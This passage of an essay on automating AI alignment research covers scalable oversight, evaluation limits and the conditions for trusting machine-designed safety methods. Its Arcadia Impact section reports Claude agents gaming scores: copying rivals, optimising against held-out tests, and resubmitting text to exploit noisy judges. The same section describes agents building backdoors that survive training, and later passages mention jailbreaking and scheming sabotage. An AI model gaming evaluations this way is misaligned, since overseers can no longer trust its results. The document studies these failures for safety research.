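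The other remedy is *scalable oversight*, which uses AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In one version, two AIs debate a claim, and a person only has to judge the step on which they disagree. But when a problem is split into smaller questions, some of them will still require difficult judgements, and existing methods can't satisfactorily recombine answers whose uncertainties are correlated.

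The paper proposes testing these remedies on problems whose answers are known, such as tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or research that people completed after the agent's training data ends. It also suggests that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies, and more accurate predictions would earn the condensed version a higher score. Reviewers would have less to read, but a false assumption behind all the original papers could remain in the new studies, because the score measures agreement with the original conclusions.

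### Automating experiments first

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more optimistic about part of the field. He divides research by how people can evaluate it. They evaluate "number-go-up" work by checking whether a measure has improved, and normal science by using experiments and mathematics. They can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, only by thinking and arguing, and their record of judging it is much weaker.

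Much alignment research is normal science, and researchers can run experiments on AI models quickly and examine the models' internals. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the normal science first and using it to improve how researchers evaluate the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, as evidence about its performance on problems of difficulty 3, which nobody can grade.

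Carlsmith argues that experiments and mathematics can provide much of the understanding needed to align a superintelligence, as they did for rockets and nuclear reactors. He is replying to the objection that alignment requires a deep understanding of minds and values, which experiments can't provide. But he agrees that assembling evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual, and that there may be no second chance if the case is flawed. He and Bowkis and colleagues disagree mainly about how easily the conceptual part can be separated from the rest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an automated search for unsafe behaviour involves choices about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them.

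In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter makes a similar point about normal science. Some published figures put the time certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed at about 1 millisecond, and others at about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both. According to the commenter, the shorter figure measures how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between nerve cells. Carlsmith answers that people could test this explanation if an AI suggested it. The commenter replies that people can verify a specific flaw an AI reports, but not its assurance that a paper has no flaws. This is a serious difficulty because a clean review is informative only if the reviewer usually finds existing flaws.

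*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a way to measure that, at least for human reviewers. Experimenters would give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without telling them about the faults, then count how many the researchers caught. The author now thinks this research agenda mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another team looks for them with an agent's help.

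Jan Leike of Anthropic argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that much of alignment research already has measures of progress, including performance gap recovered and automated audits. He admits that work on hard fuzzy tasks made little progress in 2025 despite considerable effort. He suggests that if agents lack judgement about which ideas are promising, they could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results several times. Replication would expose lucky results, but not a false theory shared by every replication.

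### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, examined three automated research runs. In each, a team of Claude agents submitted results to a scoring system and could see one another's work on a leaderboard. Arcadia also copied agents' conversations partway through and, in the copies, asked the agents what they were trying to achieve.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented groups of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could infer a missing member from the others. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the conversations showed that one agent had stopped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had ignored the public test and optimised directly against the held-out one. A third had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions in the hope of a lucky score, and admitted that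 it would have stopped sooner without the competition.

In another run, the agents had to install a backdoor that would survive further training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. A repeat of the run went much the same way.

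In the least successful run, agents had to write a blog post arguing that the AI safety community had adopted Claude's opinions, and language models judged it. After about 150 submissions, the text had hardly changed. The agents had discovered that the judges could give the same text 3.0 one time and 5.75 another, so they kept resubmitting it. The researchers asked for new ideas, changed the scoring weights and supplied a human draft, but the agents soon went back to resubmitting. Rescoring each agent's best entry at the end would have removed the benefit of a lucky score, but it wouldn't have made the judges' opinions a good measure of the evidence.

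The researchers report that their best runs were those where agents didn't focus on raising a score. Three tasks are too few to establish this, because the tasks also differed in how easily agents could check their own work. An agent can test whether a backdoor survives further training, but it has no comparable test for whether a blog post's argument is sound. The researchers acknowledge that assigning agents a fixed conclusion to defend may also have encouraged bad behaviour.

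### Which objections concern generalisation

None of these objections follows directly from the No Free Lunch theorems, which are not about whether a reviewer can follow an argument or whether a score measures the right thing. The theorems apply equally to human and machine designers, so they also cannot show that automated research is worse than human research.

Several of the objections do concern generalising from a sample, and most also apply to people.

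| Objection | Does it concern generalising from a sample? | Does it apply to human designers? |
|---|---|---|
| The score is a poor proxy for the goal | Partly | Yes |
| The best score is partly luck | Yes | Yes, but people usually test fewer ideas |
| Many results share an assumption | Yes | Yes, but probably less than for copies of one model |
| The remaining errors are ones that reviewers miss | Partly | Yes, but probably less |
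| The mistakes are of an unfamiliar kind | Yes | Rarely |
| Nobody can follow the argument | No | Rarely |

Shared assumptions reduce the number of independent observations, as with packing lists whose items all come from one customer. Reviewers learned to find errors by reading human research, so their skill may not generalise to the unfamiliar mistakes agents make. A larger sample doesn't fix a poor proxy, because it only measures the wrong thing more precisely.

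### How rare unfamiliar cases have to be

Suppose that a specialised safety method fails on 1% of cases inside its design class and 20% outside, while a general method fails on 4% everywhere. These numbers are invented. If a share p of the cases in use falls outside the class, the specialised method's failure rate in per cent is

$$1(1-p)+20p=1+19p.$$

This is below 4 as long as p is less than 3/19, or 15.8%.

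Now suppose that, for either method, a failure outside the class does ten times as much harm as one inside. If a failure inside the class counts as 1, the expected harm per 100 cases is 1 + 199p for the specialised method and 4 + 36p for the general one. The specialised method is then better only if p is below 3/163, or about 1.8%. The next table gives the expected harm per 1,000 cases in the same units.

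| Cases outside the class | Specialised, equal costs | General, equal costs | Specialised, tenfold cost outside | General, tenfold cost outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.9 | 40 | 29.9 | 43.6 |
| 5% | 19.5 | 40 | 109.5 | 58 |
| 20% | 48 | 40 | 408 | 112 |

In general, if the specialised method's failure rate is lower by A inside the class and higher by B outside, and a failure outside costs c times as much, the break-even share is

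$$p^*=\frac{A}{A+cB}.$$

The user can learn only A from a design score, and only if the general method is run on the same test. The user has to learn B, c and the actual share of unfamiliar cases in other ways.

### Conditions for relying on a method

Relying on a machine-designed safety method is reasonable under five conditions:

1. The user can sample the problems that the method will meet.
2. The score measures the harm that the user wants to prevent.
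3. The tests include classes of problems that the designer didn't use.
4. Someone notices failures in time, and a more general method can take over.
5. If opponents can adapt to the method, the tests include opponents who do so.

The user needs a sample of real problems to estimate how many fall outside the design class. If 18 independent cases all lie inside it, the user can be 95% confident that the share outside is below 15.8%. Lowering that bound to 1.8% takes about 160 cases. A warehouse can collect that many orders, and a developer that many conversations with a current model. Nobody can yet sample the work of a future system that exceeds human judgement, so a weak-to-strong method can't meet this condition for its intended use. Carlsmith's tests on increasingly difficult problems provide indirect evidence, but extending the results to problems that nobody can grade remains an assumption.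 Understanding why a method works can partly make up for a missing sample, as it did when Herrmann and Pallez calculated new packing thresholds from the item sizes alone.

A failure rate is useful only if it measures the failures that matter. In packing, the number of bins is close to what users want to minimise. A chat model's safety score, however, can improve because the model refuses harmless requests, or because an agent has found a weakness in the judge. Developers should therefore compare the score with careful human judgements on a sample of cases, and do so again after optimisation, when agents will have found where the two differ.

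Estimating the 20% in the example requires tests on new classes, and a few such tests are weak evidence. If a method passes on k classes drawn at random, the share of classes on which it would fail could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/k), at 95% confidence. This bound is 95% for one class, 26% for ten and 5% for 59. Held-out benchmarks aren't random draws, so the real uncertainty is greater. Engineers who verify physical systems such as robots sometimes list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests have covered. This would help here, although nobody can be sure the list is complete.

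A fallback can make specialisation much safer. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of the cases outside the class before the specialised method acts, and passes them to the general method. The failure rate outside the class falls from 20% to 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%. Even if failures there are ten times as harmful, the break-even share rises from 1.8% back to 15.8%. False alarms do fairly little harm, because each one raises the chance of failure on a familiar case only from 1% to 4%. But a monitor that detects a failure only afterwards protects only later cases, so it doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic.

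The share of unfamiliar cases is almost meaningless when opponents can choose the cases. Someone who wants to jailbreak a model will look for requests outside the design class, where the specialised method in the example fails five times as often as the general one. Testers should therefore attack the finished method, with time to learn from failed attempts. An automated search for hard cases is not enough if it covers only the kinds of change that its designers thought of, as in the work on packing rules. The agents that design the method may also act as opponents by exploiting the scoring system. Carlsmith argues that evaluation has to meet a higher standard if these agents might be scheming, because deliberate sabotage can stay hidden long after a test ends.

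These conditions allow considerable automation. Agents can reasonably search for a fix to a well-measured failure such as sycophancy if the developer tests the result on new benchmarks and samples of real use, monitors the deployed model, and can return to an earlier version. But agents shouldn't be the main authority on whether a more capable successor is safe, because nobody can sample its future behaviour, all the available scores are proxies, and a serious failure may be impossible to reverse. A human team faces the same obstacles, so having people make the judgment doesn't by itself make it reliable.

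A method that does not meet these conditions may still be better than the alternative. If unprotected systems would fail on 30% of cases everywhere, the specialised method in the example is an improvement even when every case is unfamiliar. Carlsmith thinks automation matters partly because human researchers may be too slow to keep up with AI capabilities. This argument is strongest when deployment will happen anyway. If a developer can still postpone deployment, the method also has to be better than waiting. Carlsmith regards extra time as extremely valuable even after alignment research has been automated.
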